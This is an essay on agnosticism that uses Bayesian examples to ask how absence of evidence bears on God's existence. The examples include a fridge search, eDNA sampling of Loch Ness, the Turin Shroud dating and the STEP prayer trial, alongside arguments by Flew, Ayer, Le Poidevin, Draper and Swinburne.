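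It is unclear what it would mean for God to exist necessarily. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article discusses J. N. Findlay, who argued in 1949 that a fully adequate God would have to exist necessarily. But he thought logic alone never implies that anything exists, so God's necessity would have to be of some other kind. One reply is that mathematics does prove that things exist, such as infinitely many prime numbers. Most believers, however, would say numbers are too abstract to be a good comparison. Others might say God is necessary in the sense that he does not depend on anything else, but an atheist can say the same of the universe.

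McGinn raises a different difficulty. An all-powerful being should be able to end his own existence, but a necessary being could not cease to exist. Believers can answer that an all-powerful being need not be able to do what is logically impossible.

Even if they are right and the idea of a necessary God makes sense, Ruth could believe or disbelieve in such a God without a proof. The ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is either necessarily 7 or necessarily not 7. If Ruth has not looked it up, she should be about 10% confident that it is 7. Standard probability theory would give the claim a probability of either 1 or 0, but that theory describes an ideal reasoner who sees everything that follows from the axioms. Mathematicians are not ideal reasoners either, and many believed Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

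Ordinary observations can also be evidence for or against a claim about what is necessarily true. If Ruth calculates that 17 rows of 23 chairs make 381 chairs, and then counts 391, she has good evidence that her arithmetic was wrong. Similarly, pointless suffering can be evidence against an omni-God, even one who is supposed to exist necessarily.

Ruth has to be careful when she says that God might exist and might not. If she means that she does not know, there is no problem. But if she means that God exists in some of the ways the world could have been and not in others, she is denying that he is a necessary being, since a necessary being exists either in all of them or in none. She also cannot argue that God is possible in this sense merely because she has not ruled him out. Nobody had ruled out that Kempe's proof was sound until Heawood found the mistake in it, but it could never have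 been sound.

All of this applies only to a God who exists necessarily. The creator that broad theism describes might not have existed, so whether there is one would be a question of fact, however hard to answer.

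## How confident to be about claims that can be checked

Ruth can have a well-founded opinion about the milk without being certain, because she can open the fridge. Her confidence afterwards should depend on how confident she was beforehand and how good a look she got.

### When finding nothing counts against a claim

Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that there is milk in her fridge and that there isn't. She opens the door, moves a few things aside and sees none. A look like this would reveal milk 95% of the time if there were any, and she never mistakes anything else for milk. If she did this with 200 fridges, half of which contained milk, she would overlook the milk in 5 of the 100 that had some and see none in the 100 that didn't. So 5 of the 105 fridges in which she saw no milk would contain some, and the chance that hers does is 5/105, or about 5%.

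Now suppose the fridge light is broken and she only glances in, so she would notice milk just 10% of the time. Out of 100 fridges with milk, she would miss it in 90. If she sees none, the chance that there is some is 90/190, or about 47%, which is only slightly less than the 50% before she looked.

Finding nothing therefore counts heavily against a claim only if we would probably have found something had the claim been true. The starting odds also matter. If Ruth had been 95% confident that there was milk, even the good look would lower her confidence only to about 49%, because Bayes' rule turns odds of 19 to 1 into odds of 0.95 to 1, so she ought to look again before going to the shop.

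Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld denied this when United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But if finding something would make a claim more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the claim less probable. Bear tracks in the snow around a cabin would be evidence that a bear had visited, so unbroken snow is evidence that none has. This evidence may be slight, and other evidence may outweigh it.

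The person in the cabin has to have looked outside, though. If he stayed indoors, he would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come. He also has to consider everything else he knows. If he shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, he would see unbroken snow either way, so it isn't evidence that no bear came.

*You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives two examples of failed searches. A person looks for her keys on a bookshelf and sees only books, and she needs just one glance to conclude that the keys aren't there. Astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet whose pull would have explained oddities in Mercury's orbit. A small planet close to the sun is hard to see in the glare, so they had to search many times before their failure to find it was good evidence that it didn't exist.

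### Two rules for repeated checks

Many poor looks can add up to a good one. If Ruth glances into the fridge 28 times, and each glance has a 10% chance of revealing the milk, she has about a 5% chance of missing it every time. This only works if the glances are independent. If the carton is behind the orange juice, 28 glances from the same spot are little better than one.

Ruth might also want to know what to expect after a run of identical results. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that after n successes in n trials, the probability of success in the next trial is:

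(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If Ruth has found milk on each of the last 30 mornings, the probability that she will find some tomorrow is 31/32, or about 97%. This calculation assumes that the chance of milk is the same every morning, that one morning does not affect another, and that before the first morning Ruth thought every possible value of that chance equally likely. People often know too much for the last assumption to be reasonable. Laplace calculated from five thousand years of sunrises that the odds of another one tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident.

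The rule gives the probability for the next trial only. On the same assumptions, the probability that Ruth will find milk on every one of the next 31 mornings is 50%.

Statisticians have another rule for estimating how common something could be when nobody has seen a case of it. After n trials without a case, they put an upper limit of about 3/n on the chance of a case in each trial. The 3 comes from asking how high that chance, p, could be before a run of n trials without a case would happen less than 5% of the time:

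(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 mornings with milk, the upper limit on the chance of a morning without any is about 10%. This estimate needs no starting odds, but it assumes that the mornings are alike and independent and that we would notice if there were no milk.

Neither rule can show that something never happens. If reliable records covered a million deaths and nobody had come back to life, the upper limit on the rate would be three in a million, which does not rule out a single resurrection. Christians would add that the death of Jesus was not the same kind of case as the others. The records would still be a good reason to start with a low probability for any particular report of a resurrection.

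### DNA in Loch Ness

Hanson thought we could deny that there is a monster in Loch Ness without searching the whole lake. In 2018 the geneticist Neil Gemmell and his team came closer than anyone to searching it. Animals shed DNA into the water through their skin, scales and droppings, so the team took about 250 samples from all over the loch, sequenced the DNA and compared it with databases of known species. According to the University of Otago (2019), where Gemmell works, they found eel DNA almost everywhere but no sign of a reptile, shark, catfish or sturgeon.

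There is some evidence that this search was thorough. Illumina's *If there is a monster in Loch Ness, this geneticist will find* (2025) reports that the team detected all 13 fish species known to live in the loch. It even detected badgers, deer and voles, which rarely if ever enter the water. But Popular Science's *New DNA evidence may prove what the Loch Ness Monster really is* notes that the team missed seals and otters, which sometimes swim there, and could not explain 20% of the DNA. Steve Feltham, who has spent more than 28 years looking for the monster, told The Press and Journal that if Gemmell could not find seals, his failure to find reptiles settled nothing.

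Feltham has a point. *A review of applications of environmental DNA for reptile conservation and management* (Nordstrom, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that reptile DNA has a reputation for being harder to detect than fish or amphibian DNA. Small numbers of animals are also easy to miss. *Assessing Environmental DNA Detection in Controlled Lentic Systems* estimated that a litre of pond water had about a 55% chance of revealing African jewelfish when the pond held 990 of them, and a 3% chance when it held 60.

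How much the survey counts against a monster depends on the chance that a single sample would have caught its DNA:

| Chance that one sample catches the DNA | Chance that 250 independent samples all miss it |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 78% |

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the chance that a sample contains detectable reptile DNA. Nobody knows whether a few large reptiles in so much water would leave detectable DNA in more than 1.2% of samples. Samples from the same spot also tend to give the same result, so these 250 samples provide less evidence than 250 independent ones would.

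The most popular candidate for the monster, however, is a plesiosaur, a long-necked marine reptile that died out with the dinosaurs. It was very improbable before anyone took a sample, partly because the loch was full of ice until about ten thousand years ago. If the odds against a plesiosaur start at a million to one, we can reasonably disbelieve in it even if the survey was poor.

The survey barely changes the probability of a giant eel, however, because its DNA would look the same as an ordinary eel's. Gemmell thinks giant eels are unlikely but could not rule them out. Whether he found evidence against "the monster" therefore depends on what the term means, and the same is true of evidence against "God".

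The earliest story of a monster there is religious. Columba's biographer Adomnán wrote that the Irish missionary drove off a beast in the River Ness in the sixth century by making the sign of the cross. Gemmell's samples could count against this miracle only if the beast's species should still be there. We have better reasons to doubt the story, including that Adomnán wrote it down about a century after Columba died.

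### The age of the Turin Shroud

The Shroud of Turin is a linen cloth with images of the front and back of a man who seems to have been whipped and crucified. Many people believe Jesus was buried in it, although the first certain record of it is from fourteenth-century France. Scientists can estimate when the flax in the linen grew, because plants stop taking in carbon when they die and their radioactive carbon-14 then decays at a known rate.

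Damon, Donahue and colleagues (1989), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Shroud of Turin*, describe how laboratories in Arizona, Oxford and Zurich dated the shroud. In April 1988 each laboratory received three other textiles of known age and a piece of the shroud, cut from a strip of about 1 cm by 7 cm that came from a single place near the edge. The containers were marked only with numbers, but the staff could recognise the shroud by its herringbone weave. Shredding the samples would have made them harder to recognise but also harder to clean, so the organisers gave up on a fully blind test. Oxford and Zurich did relabel the samples after turning them into gas, so that the people measuring them did not know which was which.

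The results, in radiocarbon years before 1950, included these:

| Laboratory | Shroud | Linen from an Egyptian mummy, early second century AD |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 646 ± 31 | 1,995 ± 46 |
| Oxford | 750 ± 30 | 1,980 ± 35 |
| Zurich | 676 ± 24 | 1,940 ± 30 |

*Radiocarbon Dating of the Shroud of Turin* converts the shroud's average radiocarbon age into a calendar date between 1260 and 1390, with at least 95% confidence, and calls this conclusive evidence that the linen is medieval. All three laboratories recognised mummy linen from around the time of Jesus as ancient, so they would very probably have recognised the shroud as ancient too, if it were.

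The original researchers calculated that, if each laboratory had estimated its own errors correctly, there was only about a 5% chance that their dates for the shroud would differ as much as they did. Casabianca, Marinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Turin Shroud*, obtained the raw data from the British Museum through a freedom of information request and argued that the measurements were too inconsistent to support dating the shroud to between 1260 and 1390. Walsh and Schwalbe (2020), in *An instructive inter-laboratory comparison*, found that the dates varied with the sample's position on the cloth and suggested contamination as one possible cause.

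These criticisms give good reason to doubt the exact date range, but much less reason to think the cloth is from the time of Jesus. The laboratories' averages differ by about a century, but a first-century cloth would have to be about 1,300 years older than their dates. Casabianca and colleagues acknowledge that every measurement gave a medieval date and that their results do not rule out a medieval cloth.

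Contamination would have to be enormous to make up the difference. Linen from the time of Jesus would have kept about 79% of its carbon-14 by 1988, and linen from 1325 about 92%. Suppose dirt from around 1850, which would have kept about 98%, had got into first-century linen. The share of the carbon that came from dirt would have to be:

(92 − 79) / (98 − 79) ≈ 68%

For dirt to have made the linen seem much younger than it is in the 1988 radiocarbon test, about two-thirds of the carbon would have to come from dirt that had survived several kinds of cleaning. Another suggestion is that the tested strip came from a later repair. *DNA From The Shroud of Turin Reveals a Surprise Centuries Later* (Nield, 2026) reports that two threads from the shroud's reliquary date from 1451–1622 and 1642–1800, which fits known repairs in 1534 and 1694. But the 1988 strip was taken from a spot away from any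 visible patches, and newer thread would have to make up most of it. The same study found DNA from maize and peanuts, which must have reached the cloth after Columbus sailed to America, but this dates some of the dirt, not the linen.

If the shroud is medieval, it is not the burial cloth of Jesus, but this does not disprove the resurrection, which Christians believed in for more than a thousand years before anyone recorded the shroud. To argue from the date that Jesus did not rise, we would have to assume that a real resurrection would probably have left us a cloth. If a first-century date would have made the resurrection slightly more probable, then by Stephens's reasoning the medieval date makes it slightly less probable. The effect is tiny, because a burial cloth would be very unlikely to survive for two thousand years whatever happened to the body. The date is even weaker evidence against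 the existence of God, since God could exist without having raised Jesus.

Dating the cloth to the first century would have done little to support believers' claim, because the Romans crucified many people and the cloth could have belonged to any of them.

### Prayer for heart patients

Researchers can test whether prayer prevents surgical complications. Herbert Benson and colleagues (2006) did so in the Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP). They randomly divided 1,802 heart bypass patients at six American hospitals into three groups. Members of three Christian communities received the first names and initials of the patients in two of the groups. They prayed for two weeks, starting the night before each operation, for successful surgery and a quick recovery without complications.

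| Did the strangers pray? | What the patients knew | Patients | Complications within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That strangers might pray for them | 604 | 52% |
| No | That strangers might pray for them | 597 | 51% |
| Yes | That strangers would pray for them | 601 | 59% |

The first two groups provide the fairest test, because their patients knew equally little. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with the prayers having reduced complications from 51% to about 47% or increased them to about 59%. The prayers could therefore have had a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The third group did worse than the first, which may also be due to chance. One of the researchers, Charles Bethea, wondered whether these patients had worried that they must be very ill if the hospital was calling in a prayer team.

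The most serious criticism is that the trial had no group without prayer. Most patients had friends or relatives who were likely to pray for them, and the researchers could not reasonably ask them not to. The trial therefore tested whether additional prayers from strangers helped. Similarly, giving one extra aspirin to people already taking several would not show whether aspirin works.

The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that God might well decline to answer prayers said for the sake of an experiment. A believer can reasonably think this, but the objection must also apply to favourable results. In 1988 the cardiologist Randolph Byrd reported that prayer helped patients in a San Francisco coronary unit. Anyone who welcomed Byrd's trial as evidence for prayer cannot dismiss STEP merely on the grounds that God does not take part in trials.

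People can consistently say that a successful prayer trial would have been stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose a woman is undecided about whether the prayers being tested ever work. She thinks a trial would show a clear benefit 20% of the time if they do, and 2.5% of the time, by luck, if they don't. A clear benefit would be eight times as likely if the prayers work, so it would raise her confidence from 50% to about 89%. A trial would find no benefit 80% of the time if they work and 97.5% of the time if they don't, so that result must lower her confidence, but only to about 45%.

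STEP is good evidence against the claim that extra prayers from strangers greatly reduce complications after heart surgery. It is evidence against God only if we assume that God, if he exists, would answer such prayers often enough for the researchers to notice. Some believers expect this, but others think prayer is meant to change the person who prays. A creator who never intervenes in the world would not have affected the results.

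### Would a loving God make himself evident?

Some philosophers think that the lack of better evidence for God is itself evidence against him. The best-known version is by J. L. Schellenberg, whose 1993 argument The Secular Web's *The Hiddenness of God* presents roughly as follows:

1. If God exists, he is perfectly loving.
2. If a perfectly loving God exists, nobody reasonably fails to believe in him.
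3. Some people do reasonably fail to believe in God.
4. So God does not exist.

The idea behind premise 2 is that a loving God would want a personal relationship with each of us, and Ruth cannot have a relationship with someone she does not believe exists. If she has thought about God honestly and remains undecided, she is an example of what premise 3 describes.

Drange objected that some theists do not think God is perfectly loving, and that one can love someone from afar without contradiction. The Secular Web therefore restricts the argument to the God of evangelical Christianity, who is all-powerful and, according to First Timothy, wants everyone to be saved and to know the truth. Such a God would have the power and the motive to convince every honest enquirer.

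This improves on Scriven's rule by applying only where we would expect to have evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it therefore works, at best, against gods who would want us to know about them.

Believers reply that even a loving God might have reasons to stay hidden. They suggest that overwhelming evidence might leave people no real freedom to choose between good and evil. But teenagers who have no doubt that their parents exist still disobey them. Or God may be waiting until each person is ready to respond well. This may be true of some individuals, but Stephen Maitzen has pointed out that at least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God, while at most 5% in Thailand do. It would be strange if readiness for God followed national borders so closely.

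Plantinga has suggested, in discussing suffering, that God might have reasons we could not detect. If Plantinga looks into his tent and sees no St Bernard, there is probably no St Bernard there. But he cannot rule out midges in the same way, because they would be too small to see. Our failure to think of a good reason for God to hide may similarly be poor evidence that he has none.

That is a fair use of the rule about failed searches, but it does not make God's hiddenness irrelevant. A person who finds no bear tracks cannot ignore their absence just because a friend might have covered them up. He has to consider how likely it is that he has such a friend. Similarly, Ruth has to estimate how likely a loving God would be to leave some honest people unconvinced. Suppose she starts with even odds that such a God exists, and is sure that there would be honest unbelievers if he didn't. If she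 thinks there is only a 5% chance that a loving God would allow them, her confidence in him should fall to about 5%, the same as for the milk after a good look. If she thinks the chance is 90%, her confidence should fall only to about 47%, the same as for the milk after a bad look.

Ruth could test how reliably she spots a carton in the fridge by asking her flatmate to hide some there, and the radiocarbon laboratories could test their dating on cloths of known age. Nobody can compare the number of unbelievers in universes with and without a loving God. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that people who deny that absence of evidence is evidence of absence may mean that it is typically not objective evidence, because it does not rest on objective likelihoods. God's hiddenness seems to fit this description, since two careful people could give very different estimates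 of how likely God would be to hide, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Believers and atheists should at least be consistent in their estimates of what a loving God would do. A believer who says we have no idea what a loving God would do about unbelief cannot also be confident that God would create beautiful mountains or comfort people who pray. An atheist should count believers as well as unbelievers. Billions of people believe in God, and if that is more likely in a world with a loving God than in one without, it is evidence for God. The atheist may answer that people would believe in gods anyway, in which case their belief is only weak evidence.

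Anyone who thinks a loving God would probably have convinced Ruth by now has a reason to disbelieve in that God. They could still be undecided about broad theism, since even the source of love and morality might not want us to know he exists.

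## How confident to be about claims that cannot be checked

If God stays hidden and leaves no traces, Ruth cannot find out whether he exists by looking. The same is true of Draggy, McGinn's dragon that no person or device can detect. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that such a dragon is in the next room. She looks in and sees an ordinary room, which is what she would see whether or not the dragon was there. The likelihood ratio for an untestable claim is always 1, so looking in every day for a year should leave her confidence at 1%, even if that figure was much too high to begin with.

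Another person's word that the dragon is there doesn't help her. A dragon that affects nothing cannot have caused anyone to believe in it, so people would be just as likely to report it if it did not exist. If the dragon had revealed itself to its owner, the owner would be a witness, but the dragon would then be detectable. Believers who say that God has revealed himself to people are therefore making a testable claim, even if it is hard to test.

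### The gardener and the dragon

The best-known story of a claim that becomes untestable is in Flew's 1950 essay "Theology and Falsification", which adapts it from the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One thinks a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. Nobody cries out from a shock, the wires never move and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener feels no shocks, has no scent and makes no sound. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

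The astronomer Carl Sagan told a similar story in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees no dragon, so Sagan explains that it is invisible. She suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan says the dragon floats. She suggests a heat sensor, but he says its fire gives off no heat. Spray paint will not stick to it because it has no body. Sagan advised tentatively rejecting the claim that the dragon exists and staying open to new evidence.

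Both claims were testable to begin with. Each qualification rescued the claim from a failed test by taking away something we would have expected to find. Suppose the explorers start out undecided about the gardener, and give a tiny share of the probability to an undetectable one:

| | Before the search | After a perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gardener | 49.9% | 0% |
| Undetectable gardener | 0.1% | 0.2% |
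| No gardener | 50% | 99.8% |

An undetectable gardener is now twice as probable as before, but only because the explorers have ruled out an ordinary one. The odds of an undetectable gardener against no gardener are still 1 to 500. The believer may keep saying "there is a gardener", but his confidence in that sentence should have fallen from 50% to 0.2%.

Scientists sometimes qualify a claim in this way and turn out to be right. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay, and he worried that nobody would ever detect it. Two American physicists detected it in 1956, and we now call such particles neutrinos. The missing energy needed an explanation, which gave Pauli a reason to believe in his particle. The explorer had no such reason to believe in a gardener, because the absence of footprints didn't need explaining.

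Flew thought religious people often behave like the believing explorer. When a child is dying of cancer, they say that God's love is not like human love. Flew asked what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us. The philosopher Basil Mitchell replied that most believers admit that suffering counts against God's love, though they don't treat it as decisive. If so, their belief can be tested to some degree.

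### Undetectable but not untestable

According to an article on the Jewish website Aish, an observation can count against something's existence only if we add a premise about how things would look if it existed. People once believed that crystal spheres carried the planets. Astronomers gave up this idea after working out that comets travelled straight through where the spheres should have been. They had to assume that a comet cannot pass through solid crystal, which nobody doubted. Someone who argues that there is no God because the human knee is badly designed has to assume that God would have given us better knees. No science has established this, and any argument for it would be philosophical. *Can Science Disprove the Existence of God?* (2004) also concludes that science alone cannot disprove God.

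This seems right, but observations still matter. Fingerprints, for example, matter to a jury even though it also needs premises about how a guilty person would behave, which laboratory tests don't supply.

Aish also compares God's presence in the universe with Rembrandt's presence in *The Night Watch*. Rembrandt does not occupy part of the canvas, but every patch of paint looks the way he wanted it to. God likewise takes up no space and reflects no light, so no instrument could detect him. But a claim about something undetectable can still be testable. Nobody could find Rembrandt by putting the canvas under a microscope, but the painting is excellent evidence of a painter, because a canvas would not come to look like that without one. Whether the universe is evidence of a creator depends on how likely it would be to exist, and to look as it does, without one. The claim that there is a creator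 is untestable only for someone who thinks such a universe would be equally likely with or without one.

### Ayer's view that there is no question to answer

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought Ruth had nothing to be undecided about. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that a sentence makes a genuine claim only if it is true or false by definition, or if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true. He thought sentences about a God beyond all experience fail this test, so they are meaningless and neither true nor false. He pointed out that this did not make him an atheist, because the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless. It did not make him an agnostic either, because an agnostic thinks the question has an answer, even if she cannot find it.

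If Ayer was right, Ruth's neighbours cannot believe in an untestable creator, Ruth cannot suspend judgement about one, and McGinn cannot deny that Draggy exists. But we seem to understand such claims. We can work out that no observation would distinguish a world that began five minutes ago from an old one, which we could hardly do if "the world began five minutes ago" meant nothing. Ayer's test also seems to fail by its own standard, since no observation bears on it. He could present it as a definition of "meaningful", but then agnostics may decline to use the word his way.

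The philosopher John Hick argued that belief in God might pass a test like Ayer's. He imagined two travellers who disagree about whether their road leads to a Celestial City. Nothing along the way settles the matter, but they will find out when they turn the last corner. Believers may likewise find out after death that they were right, but if there is no life after death, nobody will be there to find out that they were wrong.

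### Denying what we could not have detected

If claims about undetectable things are meaningful, we need to know when we may deny them. McLaughlin, Morris and McGrath debated this in the journal *Analysis* in the 1980s. McLaughlin used Occam's razor to deny that there is a three-headed hippogriff near Vega. Morris replied that we should deny only what we are well placed to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry about McLaughlin's approach with intelligent life in distant galaxies. We have no evidence of such life, but we would not expect to have any even if it existed, so it would be rash to conclude that there is none.

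McGrath made the same complaint about the gods of Greece and Rome as about leprechauns, because he had "no guarantee" that evidence of them would ever have reached him. *Default Agnosticism* defends Morris on the gods, though this defence does not help with the hippogriff. Morris required only that we would most likely have had the evidence, not that this be guaranteed, and gods as active as the Greek ones would most likely have left some.

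Prior probabilities allow us to accept something from both McLaughlin and Morris. Morris was right that finding no evidence counts for almost nothing when we would not have found any anyway. McLaughlin was still right to reject the hippogriff, because it was wildly improbable from the start. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that Vega has a fifth planet, and a 1 in 100 chance that such a planet would have large animals. Suppose too that, if it did, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them would be half horse and half eagle, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that it would have three heads. The probability of McLaughlin's hippogriff is then:

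1/2 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 200 million

These guesses are probably far too generous. By contrast, the claim that there is intelligent life in distant galaxies would be true if any of countless planets had any kind of intelligent creature. We have equally little evidence for both claims, but Ruth can reject the hippogriff and keep an open mind about the aliens. McGrath's leprechauns are like the hippogriff if they leave no traces, because the claim requires them to be small, Irish, fond of gold and perfect at hiding it.

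Occam's razor has a modest justification, because a claim that needs two things to be true cannot be more probable than a claim that needs only one of them. But it may be almost as probable, as "there is a car outside and it has an engine" is compared with "there is a car outside". So the fact that a claim adds something is not enough reason to deny the addition.

It is harder to justify the idea that the simpler of two rival theories is more likely to be true. *A Priori* considers the defence that this principle, Occam's razor, has worked well so far. But the theory that the razor works until tomorrow and then stops fits the past just as well. We ignore that theory because it is more complicated, so we are already using the razor.

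### Is God an unnecessary hypothesis?

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas considered the objection that we do not need to suppose that God exists, since nature and the human will account for everything we see. Van Inwagen (2005), in *Is God an Unnecessary Hypothesis?*, calls this the superfluity argument and gives a modern version. In this version, we would have reason to believe in God only if we needed him to explain something we observe, but science can explain everything we observe, so we have no reason to believe in him.

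Van Inwagen told Hill, in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt?*, that only the superfluity argument and the argument from evil did not seem feeble to him. But he pointed out that the superfluity argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that it is not rational to believe in God, not that there is no God. Ruth could therefore accept it and carry on as before.

Van Inwagen doubts that it shows even that much. The University of Notre Dame handout *The evidentialist objection to belief in God* lists several principles he rejects, including one that forbids belief in any being that isn't needed to explain one's sensory evidence. That principle would threaten much more than belief in God, because a long and very orderly dream could explain everything Ruth has seen in her fridge. Van Inwagen concludes that the lack of a compelling argument for a thesis never by itself makes it irrational to accept. Belief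 in Sagan's dragon seems to be an exception, but it may be irrational because the dragon is extremely improbable.

Glass's deepest objection in *Science, God and Ockham's razor* (2016) is that God is not a hypothesis at all. He thinks there are good arguments for God, but he does not base his belief on them. Similarly, Ruth believes her flatmate exists because she has met him, not because he would explain why the milk keeps disappearing. But a person who is undecided about God cannot simply assume that believers have met God.

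Glass does treat God as a hypothesis, and asks when one explanation removes the need for another. If your car won't start and you find that the battery is flat, you no longer have a reason to suspect the starter motor. Suppose that over 100 mornings, an old car has a flat battery on 10 and a faulty starter motor on 10, including one morning with both faults. The car fails to start on 19 mornings, and the motor is faulty on 10 of those, or about 53%. Of the 10 mornings with a flat battery, the motor is faulty on only one. Finding the flat battery therefore lowers the probability of a faulty motor from 53% to 10%, the same as before you tried to start the car. You no longer have evidence that the motor is faulty, but you haven't gained any evidence that it works.

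If science and God are related in this way, the success of science returns God's probability to where it started, and we still have to decide how low that is. But explanations do not always compete. When a friend fails to get off a train, learning that he was held up at work makes it more likely that he missed the train. Glass suggests that God might explain why there are laws of nature, which then explain everything else. Whether the laws are more likely if there is a God is one of the oldest disputes in the subject, and he thinks people have to win it before they can use the razor against God. If neither side wins, Ruth is again left with the prior probability.

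### Le Poidevin's argument for agnosticism

Le Poidevin defends agnosticism about broad theism by arguing that nobody can say which side has the higher probability, either before or after the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in four steps:

1. There is no firm basis for judging whether theism or atheism is more probable before the evidence comes in.
2. There is no firm basis for judging which of them the total evidence favours.
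3. So there is no firm basis for judging which of them is more probable.
4. So neither theism nor atheism is known to be true.

For step 1, Le Poidevin measures prior probability by how specific a claim is. "Ruth's neighbour has a pet" can be true in more ways than "Ruth's neighbour has a one-eyed tortoise called Gerald", so it is more probable before we know anything about the neighbour. Le Poidevin thinks nobody can show that broad theism is more or less specific than its denial. Believers make their claim less probable if they describe the creator in detail, but so does an atheist if she describes in detail what produced the universe instead.

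Draper objects that Le Poidevin never shows that specificity is the only thing that matters. Le Poidevin could answer that it is the only measure nobody disputes, which is enough to leave us without a firm basis. But there is also some reason to doubt that broad theism and its denial are equally specific, since the denial is true if the universe had no cause, if its cause intended nothing, or if its cause has nothing to do with love and morality. Similarly, Ruth would not think that "there is a one-eyed tortoise next door" and "there is no one-eyed tortoise next door" are equally likely before she has any evidence.

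Step 2 is easier to defend, because atheism covers many different theories, and some fit the evidence much better than others. Suppose that some fact about the world has a 1% chance of being true under one atheistic theory and a 50% chance under another, and that no other atheistic theory is worth considering. If the first theory has 90% of atheism's prior probability, the fact's probability under atheism as a whole is:

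0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

If the shares are reversed, it is about 45%. To say how well atheism fits the evidence, we would need to know the share of every such theory, which Draper thinks is far too difficult.

He nevertheless denies that step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. We might be unable to compare theism with atheism as a whole, yet be able to compare it with one atheistic theory, such as the theory that everything is ultimately physical. Suppose theism starts out at most twice as probable as this theory, and the evidence is 100 times as probable if the theory is true. The odds of theism against it are then at most:

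2/1 × 1/100 = 2/100

So theism has a probability of at most 2/102, or about 2%, whatever the probabilities of the other kinds of atheism. Draper thinks that nobody could show in the same way that theism is probably true, because theism could be more probable than one rival without being more probable than the rest. If Le Poidevin's first two steps are correct, they count more against people who claim to know that there is a God than against people who claim to know that there is not.

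Believers will deny that the evidence favours a purely physical world by anything like 100 to 1. Some of them will also reject the step from 3 to 4. If Plantinga is right, a person might know that God exists through a faculty that God gave her, without being able to judge how probable his existence is.

### The low-priors argument

Draper's own argument is about the omni-God. He starts with two theories about which came first, mind or matter. Source physicalists hold that the physical world existed before any minds did and produced them. Source idealists hold that one or more minds existed before the physical world and produced it. The theories are mirror images, so Draper thinks they are equally probable before we consider any evidence.

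The omni-God hypothesis is a very specific version of source idealism, because it requires a single mind that is all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect. Draper concludes that source physicalism is many times more probable than this hypothesis before the evidence is considered. If the evidence does not favour the omni-God hypothesis, source physicalism remains many times more probable.

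Draper admits that some general facts favour the omni-God. Consciousness, for example, seems more likely to exist if a mind created the world. But he thinks believers often leave out more specific facts that point the other way. One such fact is that our conscious states, and even our personalities, depend heavily on the brain. A source physicalist would expect this, whereas a believer already accepts that at least one mind, God's, does not need a brain. Religious experiences are also more likely if there is a God. But many people never have them, and those who do have nearly always believed in God already or had a good deal of contact with a religion that teaches belief in him.

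Some numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a source idealist has an even chance of being right if she guesses that there was only one mind, and an even chance with each of three further guesses, that it was all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. She would be right about all four only one time in 16:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

Source physicalism, which is as probable as source idealism, is then 16 times as probable as the omni-God. If the evidence fits both equally well, this ratio does not change. Call the omni-God's probability p. Source physicalism has a probability of 16p, and since the two cannot both be true, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

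p + 16p ≤ 1, so p ≤ 1/17

That is about 6%, and it is an upper limit because it leaves no probability for any other possibility. If the other kinds of source idealism fit the evidence just as well, their combined probability is 15p, which lowers the limit to 1/32, or about 3%. Ruth can accept this without believing source physicalism, just as she can think her lottery ticket probably won't win without knowing who will.

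### Whether an unlimited God is simpler

Swinburne rejects this way of counting. He holds that a God without limits is simpler than a God with limits, because any particular limit would need explaining. If a creator could make 400 billion galaxies but not one more, we would want to know why. He thinks scientists reason the same way. When the observations fitted both theories, they preferred the theory that light travels infinitely fast to one that gave it a particular enormous speed. The infinite-speed theory turned out to be false, but Swinburne can say it was still the more reasonable guess at the time.

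Simplicity clearly matters in ordinary cases. An essay on Leadership University's website describes a detective who finds John's fingerprints on a burgled safe and a lot of money hidden in John's house, and learns that somebody saw him nearby. Each clue might have its own explanation, but John burgling the safe would explain them all. It is less clear that a God who knows every truth is simple in this sense.

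Swinburne also thinks that some of God's qualities follow from others. A being who knew everything would know which actions were best, and would perform them if he had no contrary desires. So a person who guesses that the creator is all-knowing takes no further risk by guessing that he is good. Draper replies that this works only if believing an action is good is enough to make someone want to do it. Many people know what would be best but do not want to do it.

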